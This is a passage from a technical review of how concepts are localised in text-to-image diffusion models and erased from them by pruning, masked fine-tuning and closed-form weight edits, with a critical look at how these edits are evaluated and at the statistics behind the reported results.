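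Basu and colleagues then looked inside the located layers of v1.5. They compared how strongly each unit in the key and value matrices responds to prompts with and without an artist's name, and ranked the units by the size of the difference, expressed as a z-score. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 units during generation weakened the style, and switching off 100 also lowered image quality. Switching off a unit has the same effect as zeroing all 768 weights that feed it, so the result applies to groups of weights as well as activations. It needs a stricter test, because the researchers chose the units and judged the result with nearly the same prompts, and they report no trial with random units.

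### Diffusion transformers

Most newer image models use a stack of transformer blocks instead of a U-Net. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in three of these models in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*. PixArt-α has 28 blocks and SANA, by the paper's count, has 10. Both take in the prompt through cross-attention. FLUX has 57 blocks and a separate text branch, which is joined to the image through shared attention. FLUX updates this branch from block to block, so the representation of a word such as "Batman" changes too.

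Trying every window of blocks is slow, so the researchers rank blocks by how much the concept's tokens add to the image. For text token *j* and image position *i*, the contribution at one block is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \right\rVert_2$$

Here *h* runs over the block's attention heads, attn is the position's attention to the token, *v* is the token's value vector and W_o is the matrix that converts it into an update to the image. The program averages this length over positions, prompts and random seeds, and selects the *K* blocks with the highest scores. It then tests them much as LocoGen does, giving the selected blocks "a character walking through a desert" and the others "the Batman walking through a desert". For FLUX, the program runs both prompts and copies the text branch from one run into the selected blocks of the other.

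The test set has 1,279 targets, far more than in the earlier studies. Of these, 1,108 are artists, and the rest are copyrighted characters, celebrities, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. In SANA a narrow set of blocks dominated, while in PixArt-α the influence was more diffuse. These comparisons show which blocks rank among the top 40%, about 11 of 28 in PixArt-α, so they are better evidence of relative importance than of how few blocks a concept needs.

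The results for increasing *K* are more useful. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed about 80% of the styles, as judged by CSD, a measure of style similarity. Picasso needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12, which is more than 40% of the model. Zarei and colleagues call Picasso "more localized", but by their own figures his style is harder to remove than most. On v1.5, LocoGen had located Van Gogh's style in a window of two layers out of 16. The two studies use different measures and thresholds, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that newer architectures store concepts more compactly. The number of blocks needed to remove a style also varies by a factor of three or more between artists within one model.

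In FLUX, replacing the name with a placeholder in some blocks had a larger effect on copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities than on animals, and the researchers infer that knowledge of animals is spread more widely through the network. The placeholder may account for part of the difference. A model that receives only "an animal" will sometimes draw the right species by chance, whereas "a character" will hardly ever produce Batman. A fair comparison would measure the effect against images made with the placeholder in every block.

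How good are the rankings? Zarei and colleagues compared theirs with an exhaustive search over windows of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α.

| Method of choosing six blocks | Drop in CLIP score | Drop in CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |
| Best of 28 consecutive windows | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |

The ranking achieves about 85% of the effect with a twenty-eighth of the computation. That may be a good trade-off for a developer, but it is weaker evidence about location, because the six blocks with the highest scores were not the six that mattered most. Other combinations might have a larger effect than both sets, since there are 376,740 ways to choose six blocks from 28. The comparison also omits the average window, which would show how much of the drop comes from withholding the name from any six blocks.

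The score may fall short partly because it measures only the length of an update. An update of a given length matters less at a block where the image features are already large. The score also ignores the update's direction, so it cannot distinguish "Batman" from "some figure in the foreground". It covers only attention, not the feed-forward blocks, which ranked highly in Yamamoto and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

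### How both descriptions can be true

Suppose a network has 16 layers with a million weights each, and a concept depends on 1,000 weights in every layer. Someone testing whole layers would correctly call the concept spread out because all 16 matter, while someone testing individual weights would also be right to call it localised because only 0.1% of them matter. A concept could also involve every weight in one layer and none in the others, which would make it localised by layer but spread throughout that layer.

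CAD's edits can't show whether a concept is concentrated or spread out, because Nguyen and colleagues cap the share of weights zeroed in each row. With a limit of 0.1%, a row of 5,000 weights can lose at most five. Even if the network's 50 most important weights were all in that row, the algorithm would zero only five of them and choose the rest from other rows. The cap therefore forces the edit for objects in v1.4 to spread across the feed-forward layers. Zeroing a small share of the weights in many layers is enough to suppress a springer spaniel, but zeroing weights in a single layer might have been enough too.

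Researchers could use the scores to answer the question with little extra work. They could rank all the weights together, without a limit per row, and count how many of the top 0.1% fall in each layer. A large difference between layers would need careful interpretation, because one layer's scores can be systematically larger than another's for reasons unrelated to the concept. Zeroing the same number of top-ranked weights in each layer, one layer at a time, would avoid that problem.

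The few layers LocoGen selects also contain few weights. In v1.5 it selects two layers, whose four key and value matrices have at most 1,280 × 768 weights each, or at most about 3.9 million in total, which is under half a percent of the U-Net. LocoGen and CAD identify completely different weights as responsible for a concept, since LocoGen works on cross-attention layers and CAD's object edit works on feed-forward layers.

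Several small sets of weights, at different stages of the model, can each be necessary for a concept without containing most of what the model uses to generate it. When a model generates a picture of a dog, the encoder processes the word, cross-attention brings that information into the image, and later layers turn it into fur and legs. Interrupting any essential step prevents the dog from appearing, so none of these experiments establishes that the concept is "stored" in one set of weights.

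### Memorised training images

A memorised image should be the most likely to be held in a few weights, because it is one fixed output tied to one caption, whereas "dog" covers countless different images. Basu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion can sometimes reproduce a training picture exactly when given its caption. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that a few neurons are responsible for such copies and that switching them off prevents the model from reproducing the picture.

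*Finding Dori* (2025) disputes that memorisation is local in this sense. It searches for inputs other than the original caption that still produce the same picture after the located neurons are disabled. Such inputs exist, so the model must have kept enough information to reproduce the image.

The original result can still be correct that a few neurons may well be necessary for the model to produce that picture from that caption. But the Eiffel Tower that reappears in a Parisian street scene shows that a model can still generate much of what an edit was meant to remove when the prompt changes. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to remove a private photograph, because a model that no longer responds to the caption may still contain the photograph.

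### Concepts that share a location

Even a small, stable location may be shared by many concepts. In the text encoder of v1.4, the same self-attention layer was causal for every attribute that Basu and colleagues examined. In v1.5, LocoGen identifies the same window of layers for objects and facts, and in SDXL its windows for style and facts start at the same layer. The same layers affect the Van Gogh and Monet styles in every model except DeepFloyd. Layer 8 of v1.5 is therefore better described as a place where the name of a style takes effect than as the location of Van Gogh.

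Two concepts that share a layer may use different weights within it, so an edit that removes one need not damage the other. When Basu and colleagues changed the text encoder's causal layer to remove Van Gogh, CLIP scores for Monet and other concepts barely changed. Editing a much finer selection of weights can still cause interference. CAD's edits did so between the styles of Rembrandt and Caravaggio, which Nguyen and colleagues suspect share some weights.

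Side effects alone cannot establish that the two painters share weights. Zeroing a weight changes the output of the neuron it feeds, and another concept may use that neuron through different weights. Rembrandt's images could change even if the two painters' lists had no entry in common. Counting the entries the lists share would separate the two explanations. Two random selections of 0.1% of the weights share, on average, one entry in a thousand, so if Caravaggio's list and Rembrandt's had even a tenth of their entries in common, the overlap would be a hundred times what is expected by chance.

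## How are located weights edited?

A developer can set the located weights to zero, train them until the concept disappears, or calculate new values for them with a formula. The choice determines how much computation the edit takes and how easily someone else can undo it.

### Setting weights to zero

The simplest edit is to set the located weights to zero. CAD zeroes the weights with the highest attribution scores, which it computes from gradients. The earlier *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) also zeroes weights, but it finds them through activations and so needs no gradients. It adapts Wanda, a technique that makes language models smaller by deleting the weights that contribute least to a layer's output. ConceptPrune instead deletes the weights that contribute most when the prompt contains the concept.

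The method works on the 16 feed-forward blocks of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each block has two linear layers, and ConceptPrune edits only the second. If W_ij is the weight that connects unit *j* between the two layers to output *i*, and H_j lists that unit's activations over all the test prompts and image positions, the weight's score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert H_j \rVert_2$$

A weight therefore scores highly if it is large and the unit that feeds it is very active. The program computes the scores at each denoising step, once for prompts with the concept ("a cat in the style of Van Gogh") and once for matching prompts without it ("a cat"), starting from the same noise. It marks a weight if the weight's score with the concept is in the top *k*% of its row and higher than its score without the concept. Chavhan and colleagues set *k* to 2 for styles and objects and to 1 for nudity.

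|W_ij| is the same in both scores, so the comparison depends only on the unit's activity with and without the concept. Any increase, however small, is enough. Suppose a unit helps to draw every cat, and its activity rises from 10 to 10.1 when the cat is in Van Gogh's style. A weight of 0.5 then scores 5.05 with the style and 5 without it, so the program can mark it as a Van Gogh weight. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a weight supports the concept or works against it.

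When the researchers zeroed the weights that scored higher *without* the concept, the object disappeared from their sample images and Van Gogh's style remained.

Finally, ConceptPrune zeroes every weight it marked at any of roughly the first ten of 50 denoising steps, but these make up less than 3% of the weights in the edited matrices, or about 0.12% of the model (around a million weights). ANT instead selects only the weights marked in all of its maps.

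After the edit, a classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 1.8% of images across the ten Imagenette classes. The effect on the other nine classes is less certain. The paper reports an average accuracy of 80.4% for them, but its ten results average 82.5%. One result, 98.6%, is surprisingly high, given that Nguyen and colleagues measured an average of 78.2% for the unedited v1.4. When they used ConceptPrune to remove the English springer from v1.4, accuracy on the other classes was 62.0%, lower than in any of the ten original experiments. Chavhan and colleagues themselves noticed that removing the springer also removed a few related breeds.

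For nudity, the number of I2P prompts that produced a nude image fell from 796 to 47. For five painters, the CLIP score between the images and prompts naming the painter fell from 42.1 to 26.9, further than with any of the four other erasers. The edit also worsened results on everyday prompts, where FID rose from 14.5 to 16.9 and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 29.9. UCE did less damage on everyday prompts (FID 15.7, CLIP 31.3) but left more of the painters' styles, with a CLIP score of 32.8.

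The same procedure can change an attribute instead of removing it. With prompts such as "a man" as the concept and "a woman" as the reference, zeroing the marked weights turned men into women in pictures of people at work, and swapping the prompts did the reverse. This succeeded in an average of 87% of cases across 35 professions, but sometimes the person disappeared from the picture.

To erase several concepts, ConceptPrune zeroes every weight on any of their lists. In a test with several objects, accuracy on the erased classes was 7%, compared with 4% for UCE. Erasing more concepts removes more weights, and Chavhan and colleagues expect image quality to suffer if very many objects are erased. As with CAD, white-box attacks can still bring a concept back. One attack recovered nudity in 64.8% of attempts, compared with 93.2% for UCE.

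*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) applies a related edit to FLUX, but switches off whole neurons instead of single weights and learns through training which ones to switch off. A learned mask over single weights would have too many entries to train in a model of that size. In the paper's sample images, the target concept is gone and the rest of the picture changes little, but the method lacks ConceptPrune's main practical advantage of requiring no training.

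### Training the located weights

SalUn and ANT use masked fine-tuning. CeFlune, the method in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, does too, updating only the weights and biases of its selected modules. The mask can also be a located set of blocks. Zarei and colleagues trained only 5 of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to unlearn artists' styles, and only 9 to add a new subject. Unlike zeroing, training can correct side effects as they arise, because the loss can penalise damage to other concepts. However, it needs example images or prompts and many passes through the model. If the mask selects single weights, masking the gradient alone may not keep the other weights fixed, because many optimisers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even where the gradient is zero.

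### Calculating new values in one step

A closed-form edit avoids training by solving an equation for the new weights. DiffQuickFix, which Basu and colleagues built on their causal tracing results, edits the first self-attention layer of v1.4's text encoder. The edit is meant to make this layer produce the output for "Van Gogh" that it would normally produce for a replacement such as "painting".

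The edit changes only the layer's output matrix, which turns the result of attention into the layer's output. Each caption about the concept has a replacement caption. For pair *i*, k_i is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the concept's name, and v_i is the output that the original matrix W′ gives for the replacement. The new matrix *W* is the solution to a least-squares problem:

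$$\min_W \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert_2^2$$

The first term pulls the output for the concept towards the output for the replacement, and the second keeps the matrix close to its original values. The matrix acts linearly on its input, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \left(\lambda W' + \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}\right)\left(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i k_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

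With a single pair of captions, this simplifies to

$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda + \lVert k \rVert^2}$$

which makes the side effects easy to see. For any other input *x*, the output shifts by the full correction v − W′k multiplied by k·x / (λ + ‖k‖²). Suppose ‖k‖² is 9 and λ is 1. The output for "Van Gogh" then moves 90% of the way to the replacement. If *x* is another word with k·x = 0, its output does not change at all, while a word with k·x = 3 receives 30% of the correction. How much the edit disturbs another artist therefore depends on how closely the vectors for the two names resemble each other. A larger λ protects other words but leaves more of the concept.

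DiffQuickFix targets a specific layer but not individual weights within it, since it can change all 590,000 entries of the matrix. That is equal to only about 0.07% of the number of weights in the U-Net.

The calculation takes less than a second, which is roughly a thousand times faster than fine-tuning, and it needs captions but no images. Basu and colleagues tested it on five styles and five objects, including Monet, Snoopy and R2D2, and found CLIP scores comparable to those of two fine-tuning methods, ESD and Concept Ablation. Removing all ten at once worked about as well as removing them one at a time. When they removed 50 artists together, the average CLIP score between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

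DiffQuickFix can also update facts, such as who appears when the prompt asks for the British monarch or the president of the United States. The CLIP score for the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the correct answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The correct president at the time was Joe Biden, who has since left office.

As a control, the researchers applied the same edit to the encoder's later self-attention layers, and the images hardly changed. This result supports the choice of layer for the edit, and few papers on located weights include such a test. It provides no evidence about the U-Net, which DiffQuickFix does not edit.

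Leaving the U-Net untouched is also the method's main weakness. Basu and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights could retrain the text encoder on Van Gogh's paintings and bring the style back. For v1.4, it is easier to undo the edit by replacing the encoder with a fresh copy, since it is a standard CLIP model that anyone can download.

### Editing the layers that LocoGen finds

LocoEdit makes the same kind of correction inside the U-Net. Basu and colleagues apply it to the key and value matrices of the few cross-attention layers that LocoGen has located. Let c_i be the encoded last token of the concept's name and c′_i the corresponding token in the replacement prompt. For each matrix, with original values W′, the program solves

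$$\min_W \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W c_i - W' c'_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert_2^2$$

This is the problem DiffQuickFix solves, with c_i in place of k_i and W′c′_i in place of v_i, so the solution has the same form. The researchers set λ to 0.01 for every model.

On v1.5, LocoEdit removed styles about as well as DiffQuickFix and the fine-tuning methods. It updated facts better than DiffQuickFix but did slightly worse on objects. Basu and colleagues explain that it changes only some of an object's features, which they consider enough to remove what is trademarked about it. Styles were harder to remove from v2.1 and SDXL than from v1.5, but facts were about equally easy to update in all the models except DeepFloyd.

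LocoEdit did little harm to images generated from ordinary prompts. On 320 captions that place an everyday object in a setting such as a beach or a forest, the average CLIP score was 30.04 before any edit, 29.99 after LocoEdit removed a style, and 29.40 after it removed an object. The corresponding scores after DiffQuickFix edits were 29.61 and 29.32. Editing every cross-attention layer instead of just the located ones produced wrong images for some prompts about objects and facts, though the evidence is a set of sample images.

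The edit failed on DeepFloyd, which produced meaningless pictures. The researchers attribute this to its T5 text encoder. In CLIP, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the last token of a name holds much of the information about it. In T5, every token can draw on every other, so information about "Van Gogh" also reaches the rest of the prompt. Changing one token may leave too much of that information, and changing all of them may destroy the prompt. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the tokens after the name can also draw on it in CLIP.

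The problem matters for newer models because FLUX also uses a T5 encoder, alongside CLIP. Closed-form edits can still work on FLUX, where *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) tested UCE and a new method, DP. UCE suppressed most of the target objects but was less successful with churches and gas pumps. In the paper's sample images, DP removed the cassette player and left the other nine classes nearly unchanged. Both methods take only a few seconds. LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd may therefore be due more to its reliance on a single token than to closed-form editing in general.

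The same paper claims that pruning has no direct support in flow-matching models such as FLUX, which learn a path from noise to image instead of predicting the noise. But *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* had switched off neurons in FLUX the year before. An edit might need to change very little of the model if the concept is located first. Zarei and colleagues found that withholding a name from two of FLUX's 57 blocks lowers the CLIP score for copyrighted characters.

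### Zeroing weights to add a subject

Located weights can also help add something new, such as a user's own cat. DreamBooth, the best-known method for adding a new subject, trains the whole model on three to five photographs until an invented word, V\*, stands for that cat. *Cones* (Liu, Feng et al., 2023) achieves a similar result on Stable Diffusion v1.4 by setting weights to zero.

Cones starts from DreamBooth's loss, which measures the error on both the user's photographs, captioned "a V\* cat", and pictures of other cats. The second part is there to keep the model from turning every cat into the user's cat. Like CAD, Cones multiplies each weight by its gradient, but it uses the gradient of DreamBooth's loss. If the product is positive, shrinking the weight slightly lowers the loss, and Liu and colleagues call the weight a "concept neuron".

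This first-order test has the same weakness as CAD's scores when the edit sets a weight to zero. It is also not very selective, because the product would be positive for about half of the weights if the signs were random. The working version is stricter, but it requires training to find the weights. It gives every key and value weight in the attention layers a multiplier that starts at 1, and trains only the multipliers. It then zeroes the weights whose multipliers have fallen below a threshold.

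Despite their name, the "concept neurons" seem to suppress the subject, here a particular cat, because it appears when they are zeroed. ConceptPrune uses a similar name, "skilled neurons", for weights with the opposite effect, since zeroing them makes the concept disappear. But the original model had probably never seen this cat and had no reason to suppress it, so zeroing the concept neurons may just act as crude fine-tuning, as it may with CAD's negative weights. In fact, when Liu and colleagues trained the same weights at full precision instead of zeroing them, the images looked much the same.

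Zeroing takes less storage than training because a user needs to save only the positions of the zeroed weights, not their new values. For one subject, Cones marks about 1.3% of the attention weights, and the list takes up 1.43 megabytes. DreamBooth needs 3.3 gigabytes for a complete copy of the model. Custom Diffusion, which saves only the key and value matrices it has trained, needs 72 megabytes. A Cones list for four subjects takes up 7.75 megabytes, 89% less than Custom Diffusion.

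To put a particular cat and a particular wooden pot in one picture, the program simply zeroes the weights on both subjects' lists. In the one layer that the researchers show, only 2.42% of the marked weights belong to both subjects, which they take as a sign that the model keeps the two separate. But two short lists chosen at random would also overlap very little.

For more subjects, a second search within the combined lists, using the sum of the losses, improves the result. Liu and colleagues say their method was the first to put four different subjects in one image (a woman, earrings, sunglasses and a lake). They used CLIP to measure how closely the images resembled the photographs (image alignment) and matched the prompts (text alignment).

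| Subjects in the image | Method | Image alignment | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Cones | 0.725 | 0.361 |
| One | Custom Diffusion | 0.722 | 0.352 |
| One | DreamBooth | 0.731 | 0.344 |
| Four | Cones | 0.653 | 0.285 |
| Four | Custom Diffusion | 0.632 | 0.269 |
| Four | DreamBooth | 0.597 | 0.238 |

Cones performs slightly better than Custom Diffusion with four subjects, but every method does worse with four than with one. The paper's sample images make all three methods look better than they usually are, because the researchers picked the best two of 20 images for each.

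### The edits compared

Anyone who has kept the original model can reverse any of these edits. If a developer releases only the edited model and the file no longer contains the old values, a user who wants to undo the edit must find another copy of them or retrain the model. Cones differs because the user keeps the original model and applies the list of zeroed weights when needed.

| Method | Unit edited | Share of weights changed | Training needed | Reversible without the original model? |
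|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | Single weights in feed-forward blocks | About 0.12% of v1.5 | None | Only by retraining |
| SalUn (masked fine-tuning) | Single weights with large gradients | Up to 50% of v1.4's U-Net | Yes | Only by retraining |
| DiffQuickFix | One matrix in the text encoder | 590,000 weights, equal to 0.07% of v1.4's U-Net | None | Yes, with a public copy of the encoder |
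| LocoEdit | Key and value matrices in two to five layers | Under 0.5% of v1.5's U-Net | None | Only by retraining |
| Cones | Single key and value weights in attention layers | 1.3% of those weights in v1.4 for one subject | To find the weights, not to zero them | Not applicable: the user keeps the original |

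## How is an edited model checked?

The usual check is to generate images from prompts that name the erased concept and count how many still show it. An edit can pass this test and still fail when the prompt describes the concept in other words. It may also make the model worse at generating related concepts, or wear off when someone trains the model further. Researchers have devised stricter tests for each of these problems.

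### Asking for the concept by name

A low score after the edit means little unless the score was high before it. Stable Diffusion v1.4 rarely draws a recognisable cassette player, so an edited model that never draws one has not changed much. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* avoids this problem by screening the prompts. The researchers generated five images per prompt with the unedited v1.4, each from a different seed, and kept a prompt only if a detector found the concept in all five. They then randomly picked 200 of these prompts per concept. If the concept is missing after the edit, the prompt is unlikely to be the reason. But the screening discards prompts that produce the concept only some of the time, and an edit may affect those differently.

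A perfect score can also come from a broken model. Li and colleagues tested several methods by erasing 100 celebrities from v1.4 at once and running a face-recognition program on the portraits, both of those celebrities and of 100 others who should have survived. After the UCE edit, the program recognised the erased celebrities in only 0.12% of cases, the best result of all. It also recognised only 37.9% of the others, down from 93.9%, and FID on everyday prompts rose from 14.04 to 106.57. To catch such cases, the researchers combine the accuracy on erased celebrities, A_e, with the accuracy on preserved ones, A_p:

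$$H = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-A_e} + \dfrac{1}{A_p}}$$

This harmonic mean is high only if both parts are high. UCE scored 0.55 and ANT 0.92. ANT's score is not evidence about how well saliency maps work, because the version of ANT for many concepts applies ANT's loss within an existing framework, MACE, and computes no map.

### How far can the counts be trusted?

Papers report different I2P counts even for the unedited model. Li and colleagues measured several of the same models as Nguyen and colleagues. The last column of the table divides each gap between two counts, *a* and *b*, by its standard error, which is about √(a + b) if every detection is treated as an independent event (the Poisson model).

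| Model | I2P count in the ANT tests | I2P count in the CAD tests | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 743 | 798 | 1.4 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 586 | 761 | 4.8 |
| v1.4 after UCE | 182 | 229 | 2.3 |
| v1.4 after ESD | 123 | 88 | 2.4 |
| v1.4 after RECE | 66 | 98 | 2.5 |

Chance alone could explain the difference for v1.4, but is unlikely to explain the one for v2.1. v2.1 produces 21% less nudity than v1.4 in the ANT tests, but only 5% less in the CAD tests.

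The two groups used different settings. Li and colleagues generated images with the random seeds that come with the I2P prompts, took 50 denoising steps, and counted a detection only if NudeNet's confidence reached 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues used seed 0 throughout, don't state a confidence threshold, and may have used a different version of NudeNet.

The images or the detector must have differed between the two studies, because a different threshold alone can't explain their v1.4 counts. On the same images, a lower threshold can only add detections, in every category. Yet Nguyen and colleagues have the higher total and found only 28 exposed feet, where Li and colleagues found 63. The gap in feet is 3.7 standard errors, so a different draw of seeds is unlikely to explain it alone, and the detector version or the sampling settings probably contributed.

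Edits made with the same method also vary between laboratories. Pham and colleagues, in their work on varied prompts, had the same baseline as Li and colleagues, 743, but after UCE they counted 253, while Li and colleagues counted 182. Researchers who rerun a competitor's method have to choose its settings, and these can affect the count as much as the choice of detector does.

Dividing each count by its own baseline makes the results only partly comparable. UCE then removes 76% of the nudity in one paper and 71% in the other, which is reasonably close. But RECE, which refines a UCE edit, clearly beats ESD in the ANT tests and does slightly worse than ESD in the CAD tests. ANT's count of 23 and CAD's count of 43 don't show which method removes more nudity, because neither paper tests the other's method.

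Comparisons within one paper are safer, though small differences still need care. In the ANT tests, the closest competitor was an eraser called DuMo, with a count of 34:

$$\frac{34-23}{\sqrt{34+23}} \approx 1.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{323-23}{\sqrt{323+23}} \approx 16$$

Chance could easily explain the gap between ANT and DuMo, but not the gap between ANT's intersected mask and its single map, with a count of 323.

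These figures overstate the certainty, because one nude image usually contains several exposed body parts. If every such image contributed four detections, the standard errors would double. ANT's lead over DuMo would then shrink to 0.7 standard errors. Its lead over SalUn, which scored 51, would shrink from 3.3 standard errors to 1.6. The gap between the two masks would still be about 8 standard errors.

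A better estimate would resample whole prompts instead of single detections, so that body parts detected in the same image stay together. It would also pair the two methods' results by prompt, because the comparison is more precise when both models fail on the same prompts. It would still omit the variation between repeated runs of the same edit, which a developer would have to measure by repeating the edit several times.

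### Describing the concept without naming it

Many erasure methods work on the concept's name, so the next test is to prompt the model without it. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) built a benchmark of 206 concepts to do this. They had ChatGPT write synonyms, short descriptions and long descriptions for each concept, and asked people to confirm that the prompts made sense. A prompt for "dog", for instance, describes a loyal companion with a wagging tail. They generated 30 images per prompt and ran a classifier on them.

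The table shows how often the classifier still found the erased object, averaged over 79 everyday objects. All the edits are to Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Prompt | Unedited (%) | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | MACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Synonym | 59.1 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |

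MACE removes objects far better than UCE when the prompts name them. With long descriptions, MACE does slightly worse than UCE, and more than a third of the images that would have shown the object without the edit still show it. The ranking of methods therefore depends on how the test prompts are worded.

Such results should be compared with the unedited model's scores. Wei and colleagues score each method by the share of images *without* the concept, and for long descriptions of celebrities the unedited v1.4 already scores 92.5%, because it doesn't connect the description to the person. UCE's 99.7% on the same prompts is therefore only a small change. Art styles have the same problem, as the classifier recognises the right style in only 11% of the images the unedited model makes from long descriptions.

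A failure on these prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the edit missed the concept's weights. A description of a dog mentions a tail and a walk, and a model that can still draw these may produce something that a classifier labels as a dog. Preventing that might require removing the model's ability to draw tails and walks as well.

### Concepts that should survive

Most papers check for side effects on randomly chosen concepts, which are usually unrelated to the target. Wei and colleagues also test the five concepts most similar to the target, such as "motorbike" after erasing "bicycle". The figures below are the share of images in which a classifier recognises the concept that the edit should have preserved.

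| Model | Random objects (%) | Similar objects (%) | Random styles (%) | Similar styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 | 39.7 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 | 31.3 | 20.0 |

For objects, a test with random concepts would miss most of the damage that UCE and MACE cause. For styles, ESD and UCE cause so much damage that even a test with random concepts reveals it. Concept Ablation hardly affects similar objects, but it also fails to erase most of the target, which the classifier still detected in 83.5% of images generated from prompts that named it.

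Earlier benchmarks covered less, according to Wei and colleagues' overview. UnlearnCanvas (2024) includes 80 objects and art styles. It measures whether a prompt naming the erased concept still produces it, as well as damage to random concepts, image quality and the resources the edit requires. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (2025) has 33 concepts, drawn from celebrities, art styles, inappropriate content and copyrighted material. It also checks for damage to similar concepts, but neither benchmark includes prompts that avoid the concept's name.

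The number of concepts erased at once also matters. A method that does little harm when it erases one painter may have quite different effects when it erases a hundred, as UCE did with celebrities. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) pairs 100 erased concepts with 100 retained ones in each of three groups: celebrities, art styles, and particular objects or characters.

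### General image quality

FID and the CLIP score are meant to detect broader damage. As with the I2P count, FID values from different papers often can't be compared. Both Li and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues compare generated images of everyday scenes with real photographs, and get an FID of about 14 for the unedited v1.4. Wei and colleagues use similar photographs but generate the images from their concept prompts, and get 42.85 for objects and 130.03 for celebrities with the same model. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* compares the edited model's images with those of the unedited model, so its FID measures how much the edit changed the output rather than how realistic the result is.

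Wei and colleagues report that most edits preserve or improve FID, but the way they compute it may mean that erasing a concept improves the score by itself. ESD lowered the celebrity FID from 130.03 to 84.20 (lower is better). The reference photographs show everyday scenes, so a model's images could become more like them when it stops drawing celebrity portraits, even if their quality doesn't improve.

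An edited model can also score well on everyday prompts after losing a particular concept. Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek (2024), in *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*, erased Van Gogh's style from their own two-billion-weight model, which works directly on pixels. Two of the methods, EraseDiff and Selective Amnesia, also damaged Vermeer's style. FID and the CLIP score did not reveal this, as all the edited models except the one made with ESD were within 0.5 of one another on FID and 0.2 on the CLIP score. Few everyday captions mention Vermeer, so losing his style barely affects an average over 30,000 of them.

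Schioppa and colleagues propose an integrity metric instead. It uses LPIPS to measure how much the two models' images differ when both receive the same prompt *c* and seed *s*:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\left[\text{LPIPS}\big(G(\theta_o, c, s),\; G(\theta_u, c, s)\big)\right]$$

G is the image that a model generates with either the original weights θ_o or the edited weights θ_u. An edit with no side effects scores zero on prompts about other concepts. The metric needs no classifier or reference photographs, so it applies as easily to an artist such as Vermeer as to objects such as furniture.

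The integrity metric can be too strict, because it counts every visible change as damage. If the edited model moves a window in a Vermeer interior from left to right, the score rises even though the style is intact. The score also depends on which prompts the tester includes. A classifier therefore complements the metric by showing whether the concept is still there, while the metric detects changes that the classifier misses.

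Wei and colleagues also measured generation time and social bias, but these results are less convincing. They report that edits make generation two to ten times slower. With UCE, the time per image rose from 2.5 to 14.7 seconds for objects, but was 5.1 seconds for inappropriate content. UCE only changes the values of existing weights, which adds no computation, so the figures probably reflect differences in software or testing conditions. They also report that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias. Their CLIP-based results support this for gender, where the score rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, but both ethnicity scores stayed level or fell.

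### Ordinary training after the edit

Users often train a released model further, for example on photographs of their own cat. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that suppressed concepts can re-emerge after such harmless fine-tuning. A 2025 study by Liu and Zhang also found that light fine-tuning can restore erased behaviour.

Edits to located weights have no obvious protection against further training. The ordinary training loss has no term that keeps an erased concept out, and training can change the edited weights, including zeroed ones unless the user's software holds them at zero. Nguyen and colleagues report no test of whether further training brings back a concept that CAD-Erase has removed.

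A simple test would be to fine-tune the edited and unedited models on the same harmless images and repeat the earlier checks on both. The unedited model is needed as a control because training on harmless images, such as pictures of cats, may change how often a model generates nudity. The length of training also matters, because a concept that is still absent after 100 steps may reappear after 1,000.

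### Steering away from a concept or losing it

Several research groups have found that edited models can often still be made to produce concepts they no longer draw on request. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, explain this by distinguishing two ways an edit can work. *Guidance-based avoidance* changes how the prompt steers generation, so the model moves away from the concept but could still draw it. *Destruction-based removal* makes the model unlikely to generate the concept however it is steered.

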